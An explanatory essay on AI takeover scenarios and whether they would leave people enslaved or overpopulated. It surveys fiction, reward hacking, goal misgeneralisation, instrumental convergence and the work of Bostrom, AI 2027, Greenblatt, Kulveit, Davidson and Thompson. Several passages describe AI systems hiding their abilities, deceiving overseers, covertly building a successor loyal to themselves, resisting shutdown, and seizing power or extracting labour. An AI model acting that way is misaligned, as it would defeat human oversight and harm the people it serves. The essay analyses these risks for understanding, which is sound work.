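# Could Advanced AI Enslave Humanity or Cause Overpopulation? Takeover Scenarios and Misspecified Objectives

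## What is being feared, and what ideas does the fear rest on?

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive power over human affairs against the wishes of the people affected. Fiction writers have imagined it for well over a century, and since the 2010s many researchers, philosophers and technology executives have discussed it as a real possibility. They mostly ask whether it could happen and whether humanity would survive. Two older fears concern the people still alive afterwards: that machines would enslave them, and that there would be far too many of them. There is a small literature on enslavement by AI, but overpopulation is rarely discussed as an AI risk. It comes up mostly in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how many people there should be and how well off, and in writing about digital minds, which run on computers and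 which some authors assume have experiences that matter morally.

Enslavement in the narrow sense is forced labour for another's benefit. An AI that forced people to mine ore it needed would be enslaving them in this sense. In the wide sense, which philosophers call domination, enslavement is life under a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it ever does so or wants any work done. A well-fed prisoner with no duties lives under domination but does no forced labour. A government that used AI to help run labour camps would be enslaving people in the narrow sense, but this would not be an AI takeover because humans would be in control.

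Both senses fall under the broader term disempowerment, which covers any lasting loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future, whether or not people survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises three mechanisms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales described in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in settling humanity's future. Only domination looks much like slavery, because incapacitated or disenfranchised people might have no master.

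Overpopulation means more people, or more digital minds, than can live well on the available resources. The fear of it comes in three different versions. An AI whose objective rewarded having more living humans might raise births and prevent deaths until food and housing ran short. Digital minds could multiply much faster, since copying software takes little time, and every new copy would need a share of the same computers and electricity. In the third version, an AI concludes that there are too many people and sets about reducing the number, possibly to zero, so overpopulation is its motive rather than the result.

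### From *R.U.R.* to *March of the Machines*

The fear that artificial beings will multiply appears as early as Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein*, in which Victor Frankenstein declines to build his creature a mate because he fears the pair would breed a race that endangered mankind. The classic source of the fear of enslavement is Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play, which introduced the word *robot*. The word comes from *robota*, meaning forced labour, so the idea involved slavery from the start, with people as the masters.

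The founding story of robot rebellion, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923 in English), is set in a factory that sells artificial workers to anyone who orders them, including governments, which arm them. The robots revolt, and their manifesto commands them to kill every man and woman and to save the factories, railways and raw materials. The only person they enslave is the builder Alquist. He is the one man on the island they spare, because he works with his hands as they do, and their leader tells him, "You will serve us!"

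The population problem in the play is underpopulation. Human births have stopped before the revolt begins, and the factory's physiologist explains that robots have made people superfluous. The robots are sterile, and someone has burnt the formula for making them. Eight million robots have died within a year of their victory, and a delegation begs Alquist: "Teach us to multiply or we perish." The robots have mined a billion tons of coal and kept nine million spindles running day and night, until there is no room left for the goods. When Alquist asks whom all this was for, they say they had thought it was for future generations.

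Čapek also gives his characters two rival explanations of the disaster. The physiologist blames himself, because he secretly altered the temperament of a few hundred robots and they learned to hate. The business manager replies that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the sheer number of robots, which he says was set by demand. Many later films took up the idea of robots that hate, but researchers' scenarios are closer to the business manager's account.

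The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) take over people's lives without hating them. They follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Almost anything a person does carries some risk of injury, so the robots manipulate people into giving up all their pursuits and use medicine to make them happy about it. The robots do all the work themselves, but people are still captives in the wide sense, because of an instruction that most people would have approved. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods as a source of power while a simulated world occupies their minds. Energy is a poor reason to keep people alive, since a body gives off no more energy than its food supplies.

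Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, presented the idea as a forecast in his non-fiction book *March of the Machines* (1997), subtitled *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. He argued that firms automate because it is profitable, and that arms races push states to give weapons more autonomy. He also argued that some machines that modify themselves will drift towards a "will to survive", and that those will be the hardest to switch off. This last step is an argument from selection and doesn't require ill will from anyone. Warwick was less careful when he suggested that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing in the first game that it was the better player. John Durant, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, objected to claims of this kind. According to the blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within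 five years. Two Russian reviewers, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, called the predicted rebellion "grossly exaggerated", arguing that people would program machines to share human goals and could turn other machines against any that rebelled.

The researchers dispute whether people can reliably give machines the goals they intend. In their scenarios, harm to people is a by-product of some other goal. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared this to an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric scheme who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill.

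### How an aim goes wrong without malice

An objective is whatever a system's design or training pushes it to achieve. A satnav's objective, for example, might be a short journey. Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. Schools care about understanding, for instance, but count exam marks. An objective is misspecified when it leaves out or misstates something its designers care about. A call centre that pays staff for each call they finish has left out whether the caller's problem was solved, which gives staff a reason to end calls quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review produced with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a similar problem in an experiment where human feedback on an AI system's answers made the system better at convincing the evaluators that it was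 right, but no better at being right.

A system is reward hacking when it exploits such a gap to score well on the reward or the test without doing the intended task. An office worker in a step-counting competition who straps the pedometer to the dog is reward hacking. A related problem is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*, where a system satisfies the goal as stated in a way that defeats its purpose. An example is a teenager who is told to clear the bedroom floor and piles everything on the bed. Unlike the office worker, who never took the steps, the teenager did clear the floor.

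Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, which can occur even when the reward is correct. The system learns some other goal that happened to earn the same reward in training, and the difference shows only in new situations. In the standard experiment, cited by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was already for collecting the coin, so rewriting it would not have helped, but more varied training might have. An AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend is called misaligned, whichever fault produced those aims.

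None of these faults explains why a misaligned system would seek power. That step rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek resources, self-preservation and control. Drivers with different destinations, for example, all need petrol, and all will object if a stranger takes their keys. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, state the claim for "a sufficiently goal-directed agent". That qualification matters because a system without lasting goals would not have these reasons to seek power.

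In theory, the claim also answers a 2018 objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued that natural selection gave humans their drive to dominate and that an AI need not share it. If instrumental convergence holds, an AI would have reason to seek power even without such a drive, because power is useful for nearly any other goal. How far real systems behave this way is a separate question. Uuk and colleagues graded studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". That grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

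Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop AI systems. It can be active, when the systems resist control, or passive, when people hand over decisions they cannot take back. A firm can lose control passively when its staff no longer understand its payroll software. A manager still signs off the payroll each month, but she cannot check it, and if she stops the software, nobody gets paid. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drew the same distinction and noted that researchers had focused mostly on active loss of control that nobody had designed or ordered.

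People could lose control to some degree without being enslaved. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that people can lose this through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If automated logistics failed badly enough to stop food deliveries, people would have lost control of something vital without coming under anything else's command. The safety-engineering paper *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes a much stronger notion among its definitions, Anthony Aguirre's "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control its human controllers. Enslavement requires control inversion, so an argument that establishes only loss of control does not show that AI could enslave people.

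### The four links

Any scenario in which a takeover ends in enslavement or overpopulation has to supply four things:

1. a capable AI;
2. a wrong aim, which the AI pursues;
3. the power to prevail over people who would stop it;
4. a reason to keep people alive and subjected, or to multiply them.

The capable AI is often a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms people at almost all cognitive tasks, though passive loss of control could happen with a much less capable AI. An AI would not need robot bodies to prevail. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI with an internet connection could spread copies of itself, raise money and persuade people to act for it.

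Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for severe loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. These match the first three links fairly well. Their list doesn't include the fourth link and doesn't need to, because loss of control leaves open what happens to people. Anyone who predicts slavery has to explain why an AI would enslave people, and this is the link that scenarios most often skip. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain it, because it gives an AI grounds for taking resources and stopping people from interfering, which the AI could also do by killing them.

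The cost of skipping it can be put in numbers. Write C for the capable AI, W for the wrong aim, V for victory over human resistance and R for the reason. The probability of a given fate is then

P(C) × P(W | C) × P(V | C, W) × P(R | C, W, V),

where each factor after P(C) is the probability of that link given the ones before it. The first three multiplied together give the probability of takeover, which is therefore a ceiling on the probability of enslavement by AI. Someone who put takeover at 10 per cent, and thought that one takeover in twenty would leave people at forced labour, would arrive at half of one per cent. (The figures are only an illustration.)

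An AI would need a different reason to bring about each of these outcomes. Forced labour would make sense only if the AI gained more from human workers than it used to feed and guard them, and if no machine could do the same work with fewer resources. Domination requires only that the AI keep its power and leave people alive, which could follow from an aim that mentions people, such as Williamson's directive to guard them from harm. A surplus of biological people would require an aim that favours having more of them, while an AI that thinks there are too many people would need a reason to prefer fewer.

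The ceiling does not apply to digital minds. People could choose to create too many of them because they are useful or cheap, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

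## What do published takeover scenarios say happens to people?

Most published takeover scenarios focus on how an AI would win and cover what happens to the defeated people in a paragraph or two near the end. Any reason for enslaving people, or for multiplying them, would have to appear in those paragraphs. They usually describe people dying as a by-product of something else the AI is doing. In a few scenarios, the AI keeps some people or employs them for a while, and in others, people go on living for years with less and less say over anything.

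### Killed because they are in the way

Bostrom set out the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014). Programmers build an AI that can improve its own design, at first with their help. It becomes better at this work than they are and soon surpasses humans in every field that matters for its plans. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and behaving as its makers hope it will, until it no longer needs secrecy and acts openly.

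In Bostrom's account, the AI might begin by killing all humans with a weapon it had put in place beforehand, and destroying any automated systems that could resist. If it were sure nobody could interfere, it might skip the attack and start building, and people would die as solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres and rocket launchers covered the Earth's surface, perhaps within days or weeks. If human brains held information relevant to its goals, it might take them apart and scan them.

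Whether this AI attacks people or ignores them depends on how much of a threat they still are. Either way, it has no reason to feed and guard prisoners. It may need some human help earlier on, but not much. Bostrom repeats an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI emails orders for custom DNA to laboratories and needs only one person, whom it has paid, blackmailed or deceived, to mix the vials that arrive. A blackmailed helper would be doing forced labour, but only briefly.

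Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. He and its president, Nate Soares, wrote the bluntest statement of this view, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's online essay *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would do things that kill people, for three reasons. It could use the sunlight, water and other resources that people live on. It would have reason to remove potential rivals, including people, who could build a second superintelligence with different goals. And even if it had nothing to fear from people, machinery that copied itself could give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

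MIRI concedes that nobody can predict what goals such an AI would have, but argues that instrumental convergence makes the details hardly matter. This argument is most convincing for an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that goals involving people would complicate the story. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, they answer that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. To support the first claim, MIRI points to the horses that people stopped keeping once they had cars. The second claim is harder to establish, because companies train AI systems on human writing and on human judgements of the systems' answers. The resulting goals could retain some trace of people, as they do at the end of one of the most detailed scenarios.

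### Employed, retired and then killed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story with two endings, and AI takes over in the one called the race ending. In 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is probably working against it. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

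Agent-4's training has left it with a jumble of drives rather than a single misspecified goal. These drives include doing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about the preferences of insects. When OpenBrain asks it to help design its successor, Agent-5, it secretly builds Agent-5 around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

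Agent-5 gains power by being useful. It advises politicians and generals, trades favours, and does ordinary lobbying better than any human. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid giving it the power to talk anyone into anything, and think the story would work even if it had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. In their scenario, December 2027 is the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future, and at that point the economy is booming and most people are optimistic.

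In the AI 2027 scenario, the American and Chinese governments set up special zones for new factories in 2028. Enormous salaries attract many workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere, and an AI called Agent-5 directs every detail of the construction through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Nobody forces the workers to be there, so this is not slavery in the narrow sense. The work is also temporary, because the factories they are building will replace them. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

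In this scenario, people realise in 2029 that they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy, while everyone else either pretends to work or lives on a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them. This is enslavement in the wide sense, although hardly anyone resists and most enjoy the entertainment.

In this story, the overcrowding comes from robots and factories, which by early 2030 have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI now in charge was designed jointly by the American and Chinese systems as a compromise between their aims. It builds around people for about three months, then decides they are too much of an impediment. It kills nearly everyone within hours with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival.

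By 2035 in the scenario, laboratories and data centres cover the Earth, and the AI has engineered human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit all day in office-like surroundings, viewing readouts of what is happening and excitedly approving of it, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Such a drive probably came from training, where approval served as a proxy for good work. Agent-3, the system from which Agent-4 was copied, had a strong bias towards doing whatever looked good to its human overseers. Real overseers sometimes object, so an AI that wanted approval for its own sake would get more of it from creatures engineered to give it.

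These creatures are the closest the race ending comes to a lasting slave class. They spend their lives on a task that serves the AI, and they never agreed to it. But they enjoy the task, they produce nothing except approval, and they are not the people the AI defeated. The race ending also doesn't specify how many of them there are, so it doesn't describe overpopulation.

Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that, by this stage of the story, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans. They compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They explored many other branches and say they are not particularly attached to this one. The creatures are best read as an illustration of what a leftover drive could do, because each added detail makes a story less likely to come true.

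### Would an AI keep anyone alive?

Some researchers doubt that takeover would mean extinction, because an AI that powerful could spare people using very little of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems in check. He agrees that an AI with no motive for keeping people alive would kill them all, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he estimates that keeping them alive would delay that growth by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Because of the delay, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning brain scans running on computers, might take about a trillionth.

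An AI would therefore need only a very small motive to spare people. Greenblatt suggests that it might have picked up some concern for them in training, or that others might reward it for sparing them, such as aliens it later met and wanted to trade with. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive and have about a one in four chance of ending in human extinction.

He also describes cases in which a small motive to spare people would not be enough. An AI might value the present so heavily that even a month's delay seemed a serious loss. If several AIs were in an industrial race, any that stopped to look after people might fall too far behind. An AI might also never get round to such a minor priority, as happens in most human organisations. And a small motive would do little to protect people during the takeover itself if killing them made victory more likely. But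 an AI might spare people for a time because it needed human allies.

Greenblatt expects humanity to be disempowered in any case, so survivors would not be free. He notes that an AI with only a small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. He also counts people as dead if the AI alters them so drastically, without informed consent, that they become very different people, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. Those people would still be alive under the AI's rule, so his figures don't show how many people an AI would leave alive in captivity.

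Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's slight concern for people would probably still go wrong. In their main reply, the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI acquires a weak preference for "free people getting what they want". They expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one. People who want to conserve nature might still remove parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI that wanted to conserve humanity might alter people in similar ways.

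The preference can also be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, so that humanity ends the first time someone wishes for its destruction, or it might separate people so that they can't hurt each other. It might build a small world that fulfils people's spiteful and vengeful desires along with their kinder ones, or enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that digitises everyone's brain and leaves the copies to themselves in a simulation, where the first people to master the environment become permanent dictators. In most of these examples, people live under a power they can't escape. The AI doesn't want any work done in any of them, though the human dictators in the simulation might.

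Yudkowsky and Soares offer the examples as illustrations rather than predictions. On a companion page, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call such scenarios "niche" and repeat that the most likely outcome is an AI that consumes the Earth for resources.

The disagreement is about what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. A shopper who likes coffee a little more than tea buys only coffee. If an AI's concern for people worked like her liking for tea, it would put all its resources to uses it preferred, and people would get nothing. But someone who cares slightly about strangers will usually step around a person asleep on the pavement, even if stepping over them would be quicker. An AI that accepted small inconveniences in this way might leave people alone. Greenblatt's argument depends on this second kind of concern, and nobody can yet show which kind,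 if either, training would produce.

Even in the hopeful version, which the computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan imagined in *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), machines might keep people on a reserve, as people do with endangered species. The reserve would confine people but would not need their forced labour, and its keepers would be more likely to limit the population than to let it outgrow the space.

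### Sidelined by degrees

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in "What failure looks like" (2019) that an AI catastrophe would probably not resemble a sudden takeover by a single system. Part of his explanation is that machine learning makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, but helps much less with what they can't. A police force could use it to reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and investors could see their wealth grow on paper while losing any real control over how it is used. Every system would look successful by its own measure. Over time, people would find it harder to tell that anything was wrong, and harder to change course against many powerful systems optimizing for their own measures.

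Christiano's other scenario is more violent. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, because doing so is often a good way to score well. They would behave properly as long as that was useful to them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause some of them to fail or defect, and those failures could set off others until people could not regain control. He says little about what happens to people physically in either scenario. He is concerned that they would lose the ability to decide where society was going.

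In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. They say economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because these systems couldn't run without people. Employers needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. AI that can do what people do would remove this dependence, and with it much of the pressure on institutions to treat people well.

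In the simplest version, the economy changes first, although Kulveit and colleagues expect the processes to overlap. A firm replaces some staff with cheaper AI, and its competitors have to follow or lose business. Wages fall as a share of all income, so what people want to buy matters less to producers, who can earn more by supplying other firms and their AI systems. Land and energy then go to whoever pays the most. In the worst case, total output is higher than ever but many people can't afford necessities.

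A similar change happens in culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to invent them and pass them on. This has limited how harmful an idea could be, because one that destroyed its followers would have trouble spreading. AI systems can write books, make films and provide companionship, so ideas could spread among machines, or from machines to people, whether or not they benefited people. Someone who gets most of her news, advice and conversation from AI would also have fewer chances to notice that other people shared her worries.

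Rulers have granted people rights partly because they needed their cooperation. A government that raised its revenue from AI companies and used AI to staff its offices, police and army would need much less from its citizens. States funded by oil are a partial precedent, since many of them collect little tax and allow few political rights. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the result.

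Kulveit and colleagues' case depends on these changes reinforcing one another. People who are losing economic power might normally turn to the state for protection, and people whose government ignores them might organise through newspapers, churches and unions. If people lose influence over the economy, the state and these institutions at the same time, they can't use any one of them to regain influence over the others. Kulveit and colleagues regard the permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, and they think it could end in extinction if people lost access to what they need to live.

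People could still own property and vote after a takeover of this kind, but the main dispute is whether that would still give them power in a society that could run without them. Pensioners already live on the work of others, sometimes very well, and are not usually called disempowered. Their income is safe, though, because courts, police and voters uphold their claim to it, and those institutions and electorates are still made up of people. Past societies offer little guidance, because none could run without human labour.

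This process makes slavery less likely. Slave-owners captured people for their labour, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account people lose power because nobody needs their labour any more. The process also makes overpopulation less likely. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, suggests that people might lose control of the world without noticing and "gradually dwindle in number over the course of a generation".

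*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) separates the possible endpoints more carefully than most scenarios do. It distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people have no realistic way of regaining their influence but may still be prosperous. Permanent disempowerment would therefore include both a humanity forced to labour and one that is generously provided for.

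In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, extinction begins with an AI-related hazard that has serious effects and spreads widely. Intervention then has to fail, along with every means of preserving human life or recovering afterwards. That is a demanding requirement, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt even to an extreme disaster. Disempowerment, by contrast, can happen without any disaster, through passive loss of control. Delegating decisions to AI isn't enough to cause it, since people might keep the right and the ability to replace the system.

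Sienicki and Sienicki describe the underlying problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, which they write as

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t).

If the capabilities, C<sub>AI</sub>, grow faster than the capacity for control, C<sub>control</sub>, the gap widens. But there is no agreed way to measure either quantity, so the formula is only shorthand. A gap could also be safe while growing or dangerous while unchanging. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for any endpoint, and they insist that evidence for one step in a chain is not evidence for the rest. The same standard applies to the other scenarios. For example, an experiment in which an AI deceives its overseers supports an early step in Bostrom's story but is not evidence about whether the AI would go on to kill people or keep them.

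### Ruled by other people

AI could also help a small group of people subjugate everyone else, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that coup leaders have traditionally needed many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, for instance, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. A government that replaced its soldiers and officials with AI systems would remove this safeguard, because those systems might obey whoever controlled them.

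Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make a coup easier. The first and most direct is an AI workforce built to be loyal to the leaders of a state, an army or a company rather than to the law. The second is secret loyalty, where a developer trains an AI to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. If a military installed such systems throughout its forces, that person could use them to seize power. The third is a few people having exclusive access to systems that are exceptionally good at weapons design, hacking, persuasion or strategy, because nobody else could match them.

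None of this requires a misaligned AI. A system that followed its owner's instructions perfectly would be ideal for a coup, so giving AI the intended goals would not prevent one and could make it more likely to succeed. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the other ending of AI 2027 to show how people might stay in control, but they don't recommend its path, and they count the concentration of power among the problems it has to deal with.

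More people would probably survive a takeover by humans than one by an AI. Human rulers usually want a population to rule, and killing it would destroy much of what they had seized, while an AI might gain nothing from having subjects. Human rulers might also want things from their subjects that no robot could provide, such as deference, revenge or sexual exploitation. Forced labour is therefore easier to imagine under human rulers than under an AI, but a ruler with an AI workforce would have little economic need for it. Davidson and colleagues mainly examine how a group could seize power, rather than what it would do to people afterwards.

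### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark laid out a wider range of twelve outcomes in *Life 3.0* (2017). He presented them as options to think about rather than as forecasts, and in some of them nobody ever builds a superintelligence. The last column below applies the wide sense of enslavement to his descriptions.

| Outcome | What becomes of people | Alive but subject? |
|---|---|---|
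| Libertarian utopia | They live alongside AIs under a system of property rights | No |
| Benevolent dictator | They live comfortably under rules that an AI enforces | Yes, to an AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | They share abundance without private property | No |
| Gatekeeper | They run their own affairs, but an AI stops them from building a superintelligence | Partly, to an AI |
| Protector god | They feel in control while a hidden AI looks after them | Yes, to an AI |
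| Enslaved god | Some of them control a captive superintelligence | Depends on the controllers |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of them | No |
| Descendants | They die out and regard AIs as their heirs | No |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some of them, who feel like zoo animals | Yes, to an AI |
| 1984 | They live in a human-run surveillance state that bans some AI research | Yes, to other people |
| Reversion | They go back to a simpler, pre-industrial way of life | No |
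| Self-destruction | They wipe themselves out before building a superintelligence | No |

In three of Tegmark's twelve outcomes, people are clearly alive and subject to an AI, and the gatekeeper is a milder case. The benevolent dictator abolishes disease, poverty and crime, and divides the Earth into sectors with different laws so people can choose how to live. The zookeeper's captives are miserable. None of these people has to work for the AI. The only slave mentioned in Tegmark's titles is a superintelligence that people hold captive.

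Population comes up in two of the outcomes. Under the benevolent dictator, some people resent the AI because they want the freedom to have as many children as they like, which implies that it restricts births to prevent crowding. In the libertarian utopia, if property rights are the only rule, nothing stops a being from reproducing until it has divided its wealth among so many descendants that each can barely survive. This would be overpopulation, but it would not require a takeover or a misaligned AI.

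### Outcomes worse than extinction

A small group of researchers studies futures that might be worse than extinction. "Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" (2017), by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, discusses s-risks, or risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) distinguishes suffering caused as a side effect, suffering inflicted on purpose, and suffering that occurs in nature. An AI that ran vast numbers of digital minds as workers or test subjects, without caring how they felt, would cause the first kind. This would resemble both slavery and overpopulation, but most of the victims would be minds that the AI had created. Deliberate harm might come from threats. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research mention that an AI could threaten to hurt people to extract something from another powerful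 party that cared about them. He considers this unlikely, but thinks it could lead to outcomes worse than death.

### How many foresee forced labour?

The scenarios above come from seven sources: Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, Kokotajlo and colleagues, Christiano, Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues, and Tegmark. This count excludes Sienicki and Sienicki, who classify endpoints instead of telling a story. None of the seven predicts that an AI would keep the human population at forced labour, or that a takeover would leave the world with too many people. The nearest cases to forced labour among biological beings are the blackmailed laboratory helper, whom the AI needs only briefly, and the office creatures of AI 2027, which the AI designs to enjoy what they do. Bostrom does discuss slavery elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, but the slaves there are digital workers in a competitive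 economy.

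## Would an AI that had taken control have any use for human labour?

The best-known takeover scenarios may leave out forced labour on the assumption that it wouldn't be worth an AI's effort. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), by Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, gives reasons to doubt that. Thompson asks what a superintelligence that cared nothing for people's welfare would gain from robbing them, and concludes that it would often gain more by keeping them alive and productive. Such an AI would have less reason to exterminate people, but it might have a reason to enslave them.

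In Thompson's example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. He works through four situations, weakening people's position each time.

### An AI that taxes instead of looting

People are safest while governments can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. An AI that expects to be punished for stealing will buy what it wants instead, because stealing is the better option only if the AI gets away with it. But a government will only punish a theft if doing so does less harm than tolerating it. Even without taking over, the AI could still get away with petty theft, or with crimes that would be ruinous to punish.

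Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can't resist it, but they can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If it takes everything, they leave for good, so a patient AI takes a bit less than would drive them away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It works only if people can move and some rival would treat them better, and the AIs could end it by agreeing not to compete.

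The situation closest to a full takeover is a single AI that people can neither punish nor escape. Thompson argues that even this AI has a reason to take only a share of what people produce, because if it takes everything this year, they will have little reason to produce much next year. He borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who explained in the 1990s why a dictator who expects to stay in power may tax his subjects rather than loot them.

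The choice depends on how much the AI values the future. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything in the first period, and s the much smaller amount left to seize in each later period. Let T be what it gets in every period if it taxes people instead, where s < T < S. The discount factor, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 equal to the present value of one unit received next period. An AI with a δ of 0.9 treats 100 tonnes of zinc next year as worth 90 tonnes now, and 100 tonnes the year after as worth 81.

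Taxing for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Seizing everything is worth S now plus s in each later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by taxing if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is the extra zinc the AI would gain today by seizing everything, and the left side is the output it would lose later, discounted for the delay.

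If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10 (illustrative numbers, not Thompson's), the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so δ has to be at least 0.67. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would value taxing at 400 and seizing at 190, so it would tax. An AI with a δ of 0.5 would value them at 80 and 110, so it would seize everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself.

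He also says this situation fits the economic definition of slavery, in which a slave-owner holds a right to someone's output without paying the market price for it. The AI would therefore become "a rational slave-owner rather than a rational autocrat". It would provide food, health care and education when these raised the value it could extract over time. It would have no reason for cruelty that lowered output, but it might be cruel if that raised output. The algebra is the same whether T is a farmer's tax or the product of a labour camp, and people live under domination in both cases.

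Historically, slave owners' self-interest protected slaves only while they were expensive to replace. Owners of Caribbean sugar plantations wanted productive workers, but many worked people to death when they could cheaply buy more from the slave ships.

In Thompson's bleakest situation, an AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc. It would steal any surplus, so people produce only enough to live on, which leaves too little to be worth stealing. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. It does so when β ≥ I/E, where β (beta) is the discount factor it applies to the wait for delivery, E is the value of trade to the AI, and I is the value of ignoring people. If E is 50 and I is 20, for example, β must be at least 0.4. Thompson adapted this analysis from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial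 west central Africa.

People can use a refusal to produce as a threat only if the AI can't force them to work. An AI that controlled the food supply could withhold rations from anyone who missed a quota. With suitable machines, it could also mine ore without people's cooperation.

### What if machines could replace people?

In Thompson's model, an AI that seizes everything must then depend on whatever its ruined subjects still produce, and it cannot replace them with machines. The following calculation, which is not Thompson's, adds that option.

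Let K be what the machines would yield in each later period, after their running costs. K takes the place of s, and the condition for keeping people becomes

δ(S − K) ≥ S − T.

With S at 100 and T at 40 as before, the patience required rises quickly with K:

| Yield from machines, K | δ needed to keep people | What a patient AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | Keeps them |
| 30 | 0.86 | Keeps them only if it is very patient |
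| 40 | 1.00 | Replaces them |
| 50 | 1.20 | Replaces them |

If people make 100 units and keep 60 to live on, the AI gets the remaining 40, which is T. Since δ, the weight the AI gives the future, is always below 1, no AI is patient enough to keep people once K, what it would get from their replacements, reaches 40. People are therefore safe only while the AI gets more from them than it would from machines. The machines could be less productive than people and still displace them, since they would need to net only 50 units, for example, to give the AI more than people do.

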